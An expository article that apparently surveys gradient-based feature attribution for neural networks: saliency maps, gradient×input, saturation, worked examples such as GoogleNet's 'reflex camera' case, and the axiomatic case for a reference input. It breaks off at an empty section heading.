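# Gradient saturation and the reference input in feature attribution

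## What an attribution is and why gradients were the first choice

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. An attribution is a list of scores, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature contributed to the prediction. If the model labels photographs, the features are pixels, and researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap in the shape of the photograph. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from an image. An attribution could show the doctor which part of the image led to the result.

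An attribution concerns a single prediction, while feature selection, an older statistical task, involves finding features that are useful on average over a whole data set. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, illustrate the difference with bicycles. Wheels and handlebars may distinguish bicycles from other things in general, but in a photograph where they are hidden, the classifier must have relied on other evidence, perhaps the presence of a cyclist.

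### Classifiers and their scores

A classifier assigns an input to one of several classes. Mathematically, it is a function F that maps an input of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), to a score for a class. A colour photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so n is 30,000.

A deep neural network computes F in layers. Each unit computes z, a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below plus a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to z. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs max(0, z), so its slope is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps any z to a value between 0 and 1. It is steepest at z = 0 and almost flat when z is far from zero.

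The last layer produces one raw score per class, called the logit. Most classifiers turn logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The softmax score of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all classes, where S_c is the logit of c. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 give softmax scores of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04.

An attribution can change depending on whether it explains the logit or the softmax score. Suppose the second logit drops from 2 to 0. The softmax score of the first class then rises from 0.84 to about 0.94, although its logit has not changed. A feature can therefore contribute to a class's softmax score just by lowering another class's logit. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits when they searched for the image that a network scores highest for a given class. The literature has no single convention.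 Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function with values between 0 and 1, while Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take F to be the logit.

### The linear case

For one kind of model the attribution problem looks easy. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the products and a bias. Take

F(x) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 1

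and the input x = (3, 1, 8). The output is 6 − 3 + 4 + 1 = 8.

| Feature | Value | Coefficient | Coefficient times value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| x₂ | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| x₃ | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

The entries in the last column add up to 7, and the bias, which belongs to no feature, accounts for the remaining 1 of the output. Each entry is also the amount by which the output changes if that feature is set to zero, whatever values the other two have. According to Sundararajan and colleagues, practitioners regularly inspect these products when they debug a linear model.

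The coefficients alone give a different ranking. The feature x₂ has the largest coefficient in absolute value but contributes the least, and x₃ contributes more despite having the smallest coefficient. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives a similar example with money. An investor puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another, and after ten years has 1.05 times the first sum plus 10 times the second. Judging by the coefficients, the next dollar should go into the second investment, which returns almost ten times as much per dollar. But the first investment supplied $105,000 of the final $115,000, and the second only $10,000. Ancona and colleagues call scores like the coefficients local attributions, because they describe the effect of a tiny change. They call scores that multiply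 the coefficient by the input global attributions, because they describe the whole effect of the feature's presence.

### From coefficients to gradients

A deep network has millions of weights but no single coefficient for a feature, because the effect of a pixel depends on the other pixels. The partial derivative of F with respect to xᵢ, written ∂F/∂xᵢ, can be used instead. It is the rate at which the output changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other feature stays fixed. If raising xᵢ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, the partial derivative is about 2. The gradient is the list of all n partial derivatives at a given input.

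For a linear model the gradient is simply the list of coefficients, the same at every input. For a network it varies from input to input, but close to any particular input x⁰ a smooth function is nearly linear:

F(x) ≈ F(x⁰) + the sum over i of (∂F/∂xᵢ)(xᵢ − xᵢ⁰)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, with the partial derivatives in place of the coefficients. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore call the gradient a "natural analog" of the coefficients and consider its product with the feature values a reasonable starting point for attribution.

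Gradients were also quick to compute. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, already computes derivatives by working backwards from the output through the layers, and a single backward pass gives the partial derivatives for every feature. The obvious alternative was to cover part of the input and watch how the output changed, as Zeiler and Fergus did with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013). This requires a new run of the network for every part tested, and Ancona and colleagues report that some such methods can take hours for a single image.

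### Saliency maps and gradient×input, 2010 to 2016

The idea predates the success of deep learning. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) defined the explanation of a prediction as the gradient of the class probability at the input. The sign of each entry shows whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the probability, and its size shows by how much. They tested this on a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations. The gradients were mostly positive for groups of atoms that tend to make a molecule mutagenic, such as epoxides. In steroids, the gradients for epoxides were slightly negative, which agrees with an established finding that epoxides don't make steroids mutagenic. This agreement is encouraging, but it depends as much on the model having learned the right chemistry as on the gradient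 having revealed it.

In 2013, Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to deep image classifiers and gave it the name it became known by, the saliency map. They computed the gradient of a class's logit with respect to every pixel, dropped the signs, and kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. They had trained their network on 1.2 million images labelled by class, with no information about where the objects were. Even so, they could use the maps to draw boxes around objects, with an error of 46.4% in a public localisation contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained for the task. The gradients therefore contained information about where the object was, but the contest result does not show whether the classification depended on the brightest pixels.

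Samek and colleagues objected in 2015 that a gradient does not, strictly speaking, explain a decision. A person who asks why the network found a car in the picture wants to know what in the picture indicates a car. The partial derivatives instead describe which changes would make the picture more or less car-like.

Multiplying by the feature value moves the gradient towards the other question. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, described the resulting score, gradient×input:

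score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ

They reported that it made saliency maps look substantially better. Some of that improvement may be illusory, since multiplying by the image copies the image's own outlines onto the map, and Ancona and colleagues note that nobody had established how much of the sharpness comes from this. The better argument for the product is that, as Shrikumar and colleagues point out, it is the first-order Taylor estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. On a linear model the estimate is exact and reproduces the last column of the table above. On a curved function it can be far off, because it applies the slope at the input over the whole distance to zero. For F(x) = x² at x = 3, the gradient is 6 and the score is 18, but the output falls by only 9 when x goes to zero. The estimate can also be too low, because a function that has flattened out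 around the input (saturation) gives a score near zero however much it rose before that.

### Judging scores without a right answer

Attribution scores can't be checked against correct ones, because none exist. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, point out that a prediction is one number while an attribution has as many unknowns as there are features, so infinitely many lists of scores fit. In a linear model, the structure of the function determines which list to use. The function F(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ has an output of 1 at the input (1, 1). Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, so each could be credited with all of it, but the two scores would then add up to 2. Nothing in the function itself determines how to divide the 1 between them.

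Human judgement is a poor substitute because, as Ancona and colleagues warn, people prefer explanations close to their own expectations. This bias penalises a method that accurately reflects a network's unexpected behaviour. If a heatmap highlights the background behind an animal, the method may have failed, or the network may really have used the background. Sundararajan and colleagues found that no empirical test they could think of distinguished errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or side effects of altering the data.

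They turned instead to axioms. An axiom here is a property that researchers require of every acceptable method before looking at any heatmap, such as giving a score of zero to any feature the function ignores. Researchers can prove whether a method satisfies an axiom, and as Sarpong and Commey stress, the answer then holds for every data set and architecture. Axioms narrow the choice among the infinitely many lists of scores, but Wang and colleagues caution that a method may satisfy the accepted axioms and still produce nothing useful. Linear models don't help in choosing between methods either, because the main candidates all give the same scores on them. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any method satisfying three common axioms must equal gradient×input on a linear model, and gradient×input plus a remainder on a smooth nonlinear one.

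The other response was the ablation test, which removes the highest-scored features and measures how far the output falls. If the scores identify what the prediction depends on, the output should fall steeply. Samek and colleagues set out the standard version for images in 2015. They ranked small square regions by score, replaced the top region with random pixel values, and ran the classifier again. They repeated this down the ranking for 100 steps, replacing 15.7% of the image in total. They graded each method by the drop in the class score, averaged over all steps and over 5,040 images. Saliency maps did worst of the three methods they tested on three collections of photographs, and on one collection did worse than a random ordering of the regions. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes shares of the class score back through the layers, did best. Several of the researchers had helped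 to invent it, but the test doesn't use its rules, and the plain gradient's poor result fits their objection that it is the answer to a different question.

Ablation tests have a weakness: a network needs a number in every input position, so removing a feature means replacing its value with another. Sundararajan and colleagues observe that the resulting input may be unlike anything in the training data, and the score may fall for that reason alone. The choice of replacement can also change which method ranks best. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, graded more than 15 attribution methods on the same image classifier and found that the ranking changed when they switched replacements, for example from zeros to noise or to a local average. They proved that this happens even for linear models, where gradient×input is among the best methods if features are replaced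 with zero, and the plain gradient is among the best if random noise is added to them. In the three-feature model, setting a feature to zero changes the output by coefficient times value, while adding noise changes it by coefficient times noise, regardless of the feature's value. Ablation tests are still the usual way to grade attribution methods. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) uses a variant that also adds features back in order of their attribution scores, and it tests two kinds of replacement because of this sensitivity.

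### The comparison inside the linear example

Multiplying each coefficient by its feature's value also relies on a replacement value, in this case zero. Each product in the table is the change in output from setting that feature to zero, and the leftover 1 is the output when all three features are zero. But zero does not always represent the absence of a feature. Simonyan and colleagues subtracted the average training image from the images they used to train their network, so an input of zeros represented the average image rather than a black one.

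Suppose the person asking about the input (3, 1, 8) wants to compare it with an ordinary case, (2, 1, 10), for which the same model gives 7. The output for (3, 1, 8) is 1 higher, and this difference splits into 2 for x₁, 0 for x₂ and −1 for x₃. The contribution of x₃ has changed from 4 to −1, although the model and the input are the same. Both lists of scores are arithmetically correct, so how much a feature contributed depends on what the input is compared with.

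## Why the gradient can be near zero for a feature that matters

The linear model's coefficients were enough to compare (3, 1, 8) with (2, 1, 10). In a deep network, the gradient gives the slope at only one of the two inputs being compared. If the output rose between them and then levelled off, the gradient doesn't reflect that rise.

### Defining saturation

A model's output is saturated when it is nearly flat around an input. The gradient for a feature is then small, even though a larger change to the feature would change the output. A single unit can saturate, as a sigmoid does when its input is far from zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, pointed out that a whole network can also saturate, and that an important feature may then have a tiny gradient.

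A feature that the network ignores also has a gradient of zero, but it does so at every input, and changing the feature never affects the output. A saturated feature has a near-zero gradient around the input and a larger one somewhere farther away, because the output can't differ between two values of the feature if it is flat all the way between them. The gradient at the input is near zero in both cases, so it can't be used to distinguish a saturated feature from an ignored one.

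The size of a gradient depends on the feature's units, so it can't show on its own whether the output is saturated. Switching from metres to millimetres, for example, divides the gradient by a thousand. It is better to compare the gradient with the average slope over a range, which is the change in output divided by the change in the feature. If the gradient at the input is far below that average, the output is saturated with respect to that range. Because saturation depends on the range, a network can be saturated at a photograph relative to a black image but not relative to a slightly different photograph.

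### A clipped unit

A single feature and a single ReLU are enough to produce the effect. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

at x = 2. As long as x is below 1, the ReLU passes 1 − x through unchanged and f(x) = x. Once x exceeds 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and f stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is therefore 0, and gradient×input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet the output is 1 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, and x is the only feature there is.

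A ReLU's output has a minimum of zero but no maximum. The minus signs in f turn that minimum into a maximum, and negative weights have the same effect in a larger network. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the units along each route from the output to a feature. A ReLU on its flat side has a slope of 0, so any route through it adds nothing to the feature's gradient.

A feature's gradient can also be zero when the function is at its floor. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the input (0, 0), where both partial derivatives are zero, although the output starts to rise as soon as x₁ + x₂ passes 2. Smooth replacements for the ReLU reduce the problem but don't remove it. For example, the slope of softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is never exactly zero, but it is only 0.0067 at z = −5.

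Someone who distrusts the gradient can remove the feature and see whether the output changes. In the clipped unit, setting x to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, which shows that the output depends on x.

### Redundant features

That check fails when two features supply the same evidence. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, the paper that sets out the attribution method DeepLIFT, describe a small network that computes

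y = min(i₁ + i₂, 1)

An example is a network with one ReLU, h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), and the output y = 1 − h. If the features i₁ and i₂ are each 0 or 1, the output is 1 when at least one is present.

| i₁ | i₂ | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is past the point where the output stops rising, so both partial derivatives are zero. Removing either i₁ or i₂ alone lowers the sum to 1 but leaves the output at 1. The gradient and single-feature removal therefore both give each feature a score of zero, even though removing both features lowers the output to 0.

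The two removal scores add up to 0 here, whereas for the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1) they added up to 2, although the output is 1 in both cases. In 2016 Sundararajan and colleagues called this a common pitfall of removal-based scores, which are too large when features work jointly and too small when they work as alternatives.

More redundancy makes the flat region wider. If ten features all equal 1 and the output is min(i₁ + … + i₁₀, 1), any nine can be removed without changing the output. Photographs are probably closer to this case than to the clipped unit, because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. An ablation test would show a drop only at the tenth removal, so it would give little information about the first nine features.

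### Squashing at the output

The softmax function flattens the output even if the network beneath it responds steadily to every feature. With two classes, the softmax score p of a class depends only on the margin m, the difference between its logit and the other one:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−m))

This is the sigmoid. Its derivative is

dp/dm = e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m))²

which splits into two factors, 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)). The first is p and the second is 1 − p, so

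dp/dm = p(1 − p)

By the chain rule, the partial derivative of p with respect to a feature is p(1 − p) times the partial derivative of the margin.

| Margin m | p | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 |

Raising the margin from 0 to 10 shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 5,500, even if the feature still affects the margin just as strongly. The gradient shrinks as much at −5 and −10 as it does at 5 and 10, so it is also tiny for a class that the network has almost ruled out.

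*Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (Miglani, Kokhlikyan et al., 2020) gives the derivative for any number of classes, where the other logits also contribute terms. The factor p(1 − p) still multiplies the whole expression if the margin is defined as the class's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(S) over the other classes.

Squashing shrinks every feature's gradient by the same factor, so it does not change the order of the features within one prediction. A heatmap scaled to its own brightest pixel looks the same at a margin of 10 as it would without the factor. But a feature's score may be thousands of times smaller in a confident prediction than in a doubtful one, even if the feature has the same effect on the margin in both. Shrikumar and colleagues prefer to explain the logit because doing so avoids this problem. Explaining the logit does not fix flat regions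 inside the network, such as those in the clipped unit and the redundant pair, where the gradient may vanish for some features but not others.

### A smooth curve

Saturation also comes in degrees. Sarpong and Commey use

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x)

which has no corner and no point where the slope is exactly zero. The slope is 5·exp(−5x). Between x = 0 and x = 1 the output rises by 0.993, but at x = 1 the slope is down to 0.034. The average slope over that range is 0.993, about 29 times as large.

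| x | f(x) | Slope | Gradient×input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.393 | 3.033 | 0.303 |
| 0.2 | 0.632 | 1.839 | 0.368 |
| 0.5 | 0.918 | 0.410 | 0.205 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 |

The score in the last column peaks at x = 0.2 and then falls, even though the output keeps rising as the feature increases.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) credits gradient×input with mitigating saturation. The four functions don't support that. In the clipped unit and the redundant pair, the gradient is exactly zero, so multiplying it by the input still gives zero. On the smooth curve at x = 1, multiplying by x leaves the gradient unchanged. A large feature value can enlarge a small gradient, but the increase is unrelated to the rise in output that the gradient doesn't reflect. The DeepLIFT paper states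 that gradient×input does not solve the saturation problem.

### Other troubles with gradients

Three other problems with gradients are easy to confuse with saturation.

Vanishing gradients are a training problem. A training algorithm adjusts each weight using the derivative of the loss (the measure of the network's error) with respect to that weight, and backpropagation computes this derivative by multiplying one factor per layer. The slope of a sigmoid is at most 0.25, so ten sigmoid layers can contribute a factor of at most about 0.000001, before counting the weights, and the early layers may hardly learn. Attribution uses the derivative of the trained network's output with respect to its input. The same flat units can shrink both derivatives, but neither problem implies the other. The usual classifier loss is −ln p, where p is the softmax score of the correct class. The derivative of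 p with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the loss is −p(1 − p)/p, or −(1 − p). When the network is confidently wrong, the derivative of p is nearly zero but the derivative of the loss is close to its maximum size, so the network can still learn.

Gradient shattering concerns how the gradient varies from one input to the next. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained ReLU networks with a single number as input and 200 units in each layer, and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slopes looked like white noise, so the slope at one input did not help predict the slope at the next. They also proved that, under a standard way of setting the initial weights, the typical size of the gradient stays the same at any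 depth, but the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling to about 0.001 after ten layers.

A shattered gradient is therefore erratic but not small. Averaging the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of the input smooths out a shattered gradient, and Sarpong and Commey recommend it for that purpose. Averaging does not help with the clipped unit at x = 2, because the slope is zero at every copy that stays above 1.

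It is less clear how much shattering affects the networks people want to explain. The proof applies to networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. They also found that it is much weaker in residual networks, whose skip connections add a layer's input to its output. When these networks use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside each layer, the correlation is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the depth, instead of halving at each layer.

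The last problem is a jump in the gradient at a threshold. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate it with a single ReLU that has a bias of −10, so that y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, the gradient and gradient×input are both 0. At x = 10.01, the gradient is 1 and gradient×input is 10.01, although the output has risen by only 0.01. The scores would sum to the output only if the bias were given a score of −10. Just above the threshold, the input's score is therefore about a thousand times too large, whereas saturation makes scores too small. Below the threshold, a score of 0 is correct in a comparison with x = 0, because the output is 0 at both inputs, so the zero gradient there isn't a case of saturation.

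### Saturation in GoogleNet

These small functions show that saturation can happen. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues tested whether it happens in a network that people used: GoogleNet, a 22-layer classifier trained to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They took 30 randomly chosen photographs and multiplied every pixel value by a number α (alpha) between 0 and 1, where 0 gives a black image and 1 gives the original. For each photograph, they plotted the softmax score of the top-scoring class against α.

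Every curve flattened as α increased. For most photographs, the curve was already flat from about α = 0.2, when the image had a fifth of its original brightness. Output squashing cannot be the whole explanation, because some curves levelled off at scores well below 1, where p(1 − p) is not small, and the logits of the winning classes also flattened.

The flattening also occurred inside the network. Sundararajan and colleagues compared the unit outputs in middle layers for the dimmed photograph with those for the original, and found that the distance between them levelled off as α increased. In the deepest of these layers, which has 50,176 units, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6. Cosine distance depends on the proportions among the units' outputs and ignores their overall strength, so the pattern in that layer was nearly final well before the photograph reached full brightness.

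These curves may be flat simply because a dim photograph of a camera still shows a camera, and a good classifier should give it the same label. Sundararajan and colleagues presume that the network learned this from some dark photographs in ImageNet. A flat curve means that the output has stopped responding to brightness, which changes all pixels together in fixed proportions. The gradient can still be sizeable in other directions. The curves are therefore good evidence that most of the rise happened far from the input, but weaker evidence that each pixel's gradient at the input was small.

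### The reflex camera

GoogleNet labelled one photograph "reflex camera" with a softmax score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it, where a person would see nothing relevant. To find out whether the network relied on those regions or the gradients were misleading, Sundararajan and colleagues blacked out the regions and ran the network again. The label stayed the same and the score rose slightly, to 0.9966. In the altered image, most of the large gradients still lay outside the camera.

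They concluded that the regions were irrelevant to the classification. That is a little too strong, because the squashing at the output hid a change in the odds. Blacking out the regions raised the score only from 0.9938 to 0.9966, but this nearly doubled the odds, from about 159:1 to about 291:1, and raised the margin from 5.07 to 5.67. The regions had some effect, but against the label. Their heatmap could not have shown this because it dropped the signs of the gradients, as saliency maps usually do.

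A reader who took the bright regions as the evidence for "reflex camera" would have been wrong. For the same photograph, the average gradient was far larger at low values of α and nearly zero at high ones. At low α, the largest gradients lay on the camera. Part of the decline comes from squashing, since p(1 − p) is only 0.0062 at a score of 0.9938. But squashing shrinks all gradients alike, so it doesn't explain why the largest gradients moved from the camera to its surroundings.

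### Words and molecules

Sundararajan and colleagues repeated the exercise on a language model, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word and predicts the next word. The model represents each word by a list of numbers called an embedding, so they scaled the embeddings by α instead of the brightness. In 20 passages, the model predicted a word from the ten before it. All but one of the curves started near zero, varied in the middle and flattened around α = 1.

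Given "the shareholders claimed more", the model assigned a probability of 0.5307 to the next word, "than". In English, "than" often follows "more", so "more" should get most of the credit. But its gradient was only −0.0009, smaller in magnitude than the gradients for "claimed" (0.0054) and "shareholders" (−0.0021).

Squashing explains almost none of the flattening in this case. At a probability of 0.53, p(1 − p) is 0.249, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the flattening must come from inside the network. In a second example, squashing explains at least part of the small gradients. The model assigned the word "ual" a probability of only 0.0062 after a passage that already contained it. The gradients of all the words were below 0.0001 in size, and the earlier "ual" ranked behind "after", "halt" and "news". At that probability, p(1 − p) is 0.0062, about one-fortieth of its maximum.

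Both examples rely on knowledge of English to decide which word should receive the attribution. That is reasonable for "more than", but it is weaker evidence than the camera example, where the result of blacking out the pixels did not depend on anyone's expectations.

A third network predicted whether a molecule would be active against a biological target. For 25 active molecules, the curves were flat only between α = 0.9 and α = 1, so the network was saturated at its inputs, but over a much shorter range of α than GoogleNet.

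### Does saturation follow learning?

GoogleNet was both accurate and saturated, which was surprising because earlier work on training had found that saturated units keep a network from reaching a good solution. Sundararajan and colleagues hypothesized that the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink only after the network has learned those features well and the input lies far from the decision boundary, the border where the predicted class changes.

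The loss function may partly explain these small gradients. The derivative of −ln p with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), so training keeps widening the margin of a correctly classified example, but at a slowing rate. As the margin widens, the derivative of p with respect to it, p(1 − p), shrinks. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) gives a small example consistent with this, in which a network trained for long enough to separate two crescent-shaped clouds of points was steep along the boundary between them and flat everywhere else.

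But the 2016 measurements all came from networks that had finished training, so testing the hypothesis would require measuring the same curves at several stages of training. Some of the results also fit the hypothesis poorly. The language model gave "than" a probability of only 0.53, which is not a confident prediction, and some of GoogleNet's curves flattened at scores well below 1.

The DeepLIFT paper provides some further evidence that successful learning is not enough to cause saturation. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gradient×input did about as well as a method designed to overcome saturation, and Shrikumar and colleagues inferred that saturation is uncommon there, even though their network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly. The inference is indirect, since two methods can score similarly on one test for other reasons. Still, together with the molecule network,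 it suggests that the extent of saturation depends on the task and the architecture, and that accuracy alone does not predict it.

### Measurements on later classifiers

In 2020, Miglani and colleagues measured the flattening in three image classifiers. They moved the input from a uniform grey image to the photograph and recorded the values of α at which the logit of the correct class first reached 90% and 99% of its total change. If the logit rose at a constant rate, these values would be 0.9 and 0.99.

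| Network | α at 90% of the change | α at 99% of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 0.493 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 0.606 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 0.759 |

All three logits flattened early on average, so the effect was not peculiar to GoogleNet, but they differed considerably. Inception-v3, a later version of GoogleNet, came closest to the 2016 result, while VGG-19's logit reached 90% of its change only after almost half the distance. Miglani and colleagues also found that the size of the gradient in the flat part of Inception-v3's curve remained well above zero, which confirms that a flat curve and a vanishing gradient are separate findings.

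All of these are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which divide the image into patches and exchange information between them at every layer. Direct measurements of this kind are hard to find for vision transformers. The closest evidence comes from *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025). It graded attribution methods on ResNet-50 and on a Swin transformer, which exchanges information between patches within local windows of the image. One version of the test kept only the highest-scored pixels, retrained the network's last layer on the reduced images and measured its accuracy. Another version removed those pixels instead.

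Integrated gradients averages gradients along the straight line from a reference input to the actual input. On the Swin transformer, it did hardly better than a random ordering of the pixels and performed much like gradient×input. Cai and colleagues suggest that a long saturated stretch may be responsible. If the model's output is flat along most of the line, most of the gradients in the average come from the flat part, and the average resembles the gradient at the input. They also consider the possibility that positive and negative contributions cancel along the line.

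Adding noise to the points on the line restored the method's performance, and they take this as a sign that averaging over many paths reveals the cancelled contributions. But noise would also help if the gradients were merely erratic, as in shattering, so the improvement doesn't show which explanation is right. Plotting the transformer's output against α, as in the GoogleNet plots, would at least show whether the flat stretch exists.

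## The sensitivity property and the case for a reference input

The clipped unit f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) outputs 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, but its slope at x = 2 is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues turned this example into a formal requirement in 2017. The requirement involves comparing the input with a second one, the reference input, which many papers call the baseline.

### Sensitivity and the dummy property

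Let x be the input, x′ the reference input and Aᵢ the score of feature i. A method has the sensitivity property, usually called Sensitivity(a) in the literature, if Aᵢ is non-zero whenever x and x′ differ only in feature i and F(x) differs from F(x′). The clipped unit with x = 2 and x′ = 0 meets both conditions, but the gradient and gradient×input both give x a score of zero. The property has to hold for every function and every pair of inputs, so both methods violate it.

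Sensitivity is a weak requirement. A score of 0.001 would satisfy it in the clipped unit, where the output differs from its reference value by 1. It also applies only when the input and reference differ in a single feature, so it doesn't cover the redundant pair, min(i₁ + i₂, 1), at (1, 1). Both features differ from the reference (0, 0), and changing just one of them to 0 leaves the output at 1. A method could give both features a score of zero without violating sensitivity. Completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), rules out both the 0.001 score and the pair of zeros.

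The dummy property, or Sensitivity(b), rules out the opposite error. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, define it as requiring Aᵢ = 0 if changing feature i never changes the output, whatever values the other features have. The gradient has this property because the derivative of a constant is zero. A method that scored every feature 1 would satisfy sensitivity but violate the dummy property, and one that scored every feature 0 would do the reverse.

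The word "sensitivity" has other uses in this literature. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) uses it for completeness, Sensitivity(a) and the dummy property together. The paper also requires scores to be insensitive to small perturbations, meaning that a tiny change to the input that leaves the decision the same should not change the scores much. This requirement is separate from the sensitivity property. At x = 2, the clipped unit's gradient does not change under small amounts of noise, yet it violates sensitivity. For the threshold unit max(0, x − 10), gradient×input just above the threshold is non-zero, as sensitivity requires in a comparison with x′ = 0, but it is unstable.

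Ancona and colleagues use the name Sensitivity-n for another property, which holds when the scores of any n features add up to the change in output when those features are set to zero. If n is the total number of features, this is completeness with a reference of zero. They proved that none of the methods they compared satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n unless the model behaves linearly.

### The argument for a reference input

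The definition of sensitivity already includes a reference input, so it can't show that a method needs one. The case for a reference input is a longer argument:

1. An attribution explains why the output has its actual value rather than some other value.
2. The derivative at an input describes only the effect of small changes to that input.
3. The output at the alternative can be different even though the derivative at the input is zero.
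4. A method therefore needs information from somewhere other than the input.
5. The answer depends on the alternative, so somebody has to specify it.

The claim about small changes follows from the definition of a derivative, and the clipped unit proves that the output can differ where the derivative is zero. The claim that an attribution has to explain one value rather than another is less obvious. Sundararajan and colleagues defend it by arguing that people who blame a cause for an outcome implicitly compare that outcome with what would have happened without the cause. In a network, the reference input represents the cause's absence. Shrikumar and colleagues, in the DeepLIFT paper, instead advise users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

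The appeal to blame suggests that there is one correct comparison, with absence, but many features have no absent state. A patient's blood pressure can be normal, for example, but it can't be absent. The DeepLIFT question still makes sense for blood pressure, because the person asking chooses the comparison. Both defences show that people who ask for an explanation usually have a comparison in mind, but neither proves that every useful score must be a comparison.

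A method can also satisfy sensitivity without a single reference input. It can hold the other features fixed, vary feature i over all its permitted values, and use the highest output minus the lowest as the feature's score. This score has the dummy property too. For the clipped unit, the score is 1 if x can range from 0 to 2, but 4 if x can go down to −3, because the output then also falls to −3. The user therefore still has to choose a range. The score is also never negative, so it doesn't show whether the feature's actual value raised or lowered the output.

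### Small changes and whole contributions

The gradient measures how much a small change in the input would change the output, which is also worth knowing. In the clipped unit at x = 2, no small change has any effect, so a score of zero is correct. Ancona and colleagues consider such local attributions the right choice for working out how to change an input to get a desired output. For example, they can be used to construct adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a classifier fail. Ancona and colleagues recommend global attributions for explaining a prediction.

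According to Ancona and colleagues, the two tasks converge only when the model is linear. Even then the scores can differ, as they did in the investment example. A linear model is special because its coefficients are enough to answer both questions for any reference input.

Shrikumar and colleagues consider the plain gradient limited because it uses no reference. That criticism is fair if the user wants to know how larger changes to the input affect the output, but not if the user is asking only about very small changes. Ancona and colleagues mention a result that a saliency map can be derived by comparing the input with a point infinitesimally close to it. On that view, even the gradient involves an alternative input, but one too close to the original for the change in a saturated feature to affect the output.

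### The zero in gradient×input

Gradient×input uses a reference input of zero, although it seems to need none. As Shrikumar and colleagues point out, the reference is zero because the method estimates the change in output from setting the input to zero. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) lists gradient×input among the global methods, which it defines as those that analyse the output difference between the input and a selected reference.

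Because the reference is implicit, it can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a model computes 2x and x is 3. The output and the score are both 6. Now suppose the software subtracts the average value, 2, before passing the feature to the model. The model receives u = 1 and has to compute 2u + 4 to give the same output, but the feature's score drops to 2 because the comparison is now with the average instead of x = 0. *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (2026) argues more generally that interpretation methods tend to ignore their baseline, which often leads to imprecise or incorrect results.

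Having a reference does not solve the saturation problem by itself, because gradient×input still uses only the slope at the input.

### Networks without bias terms

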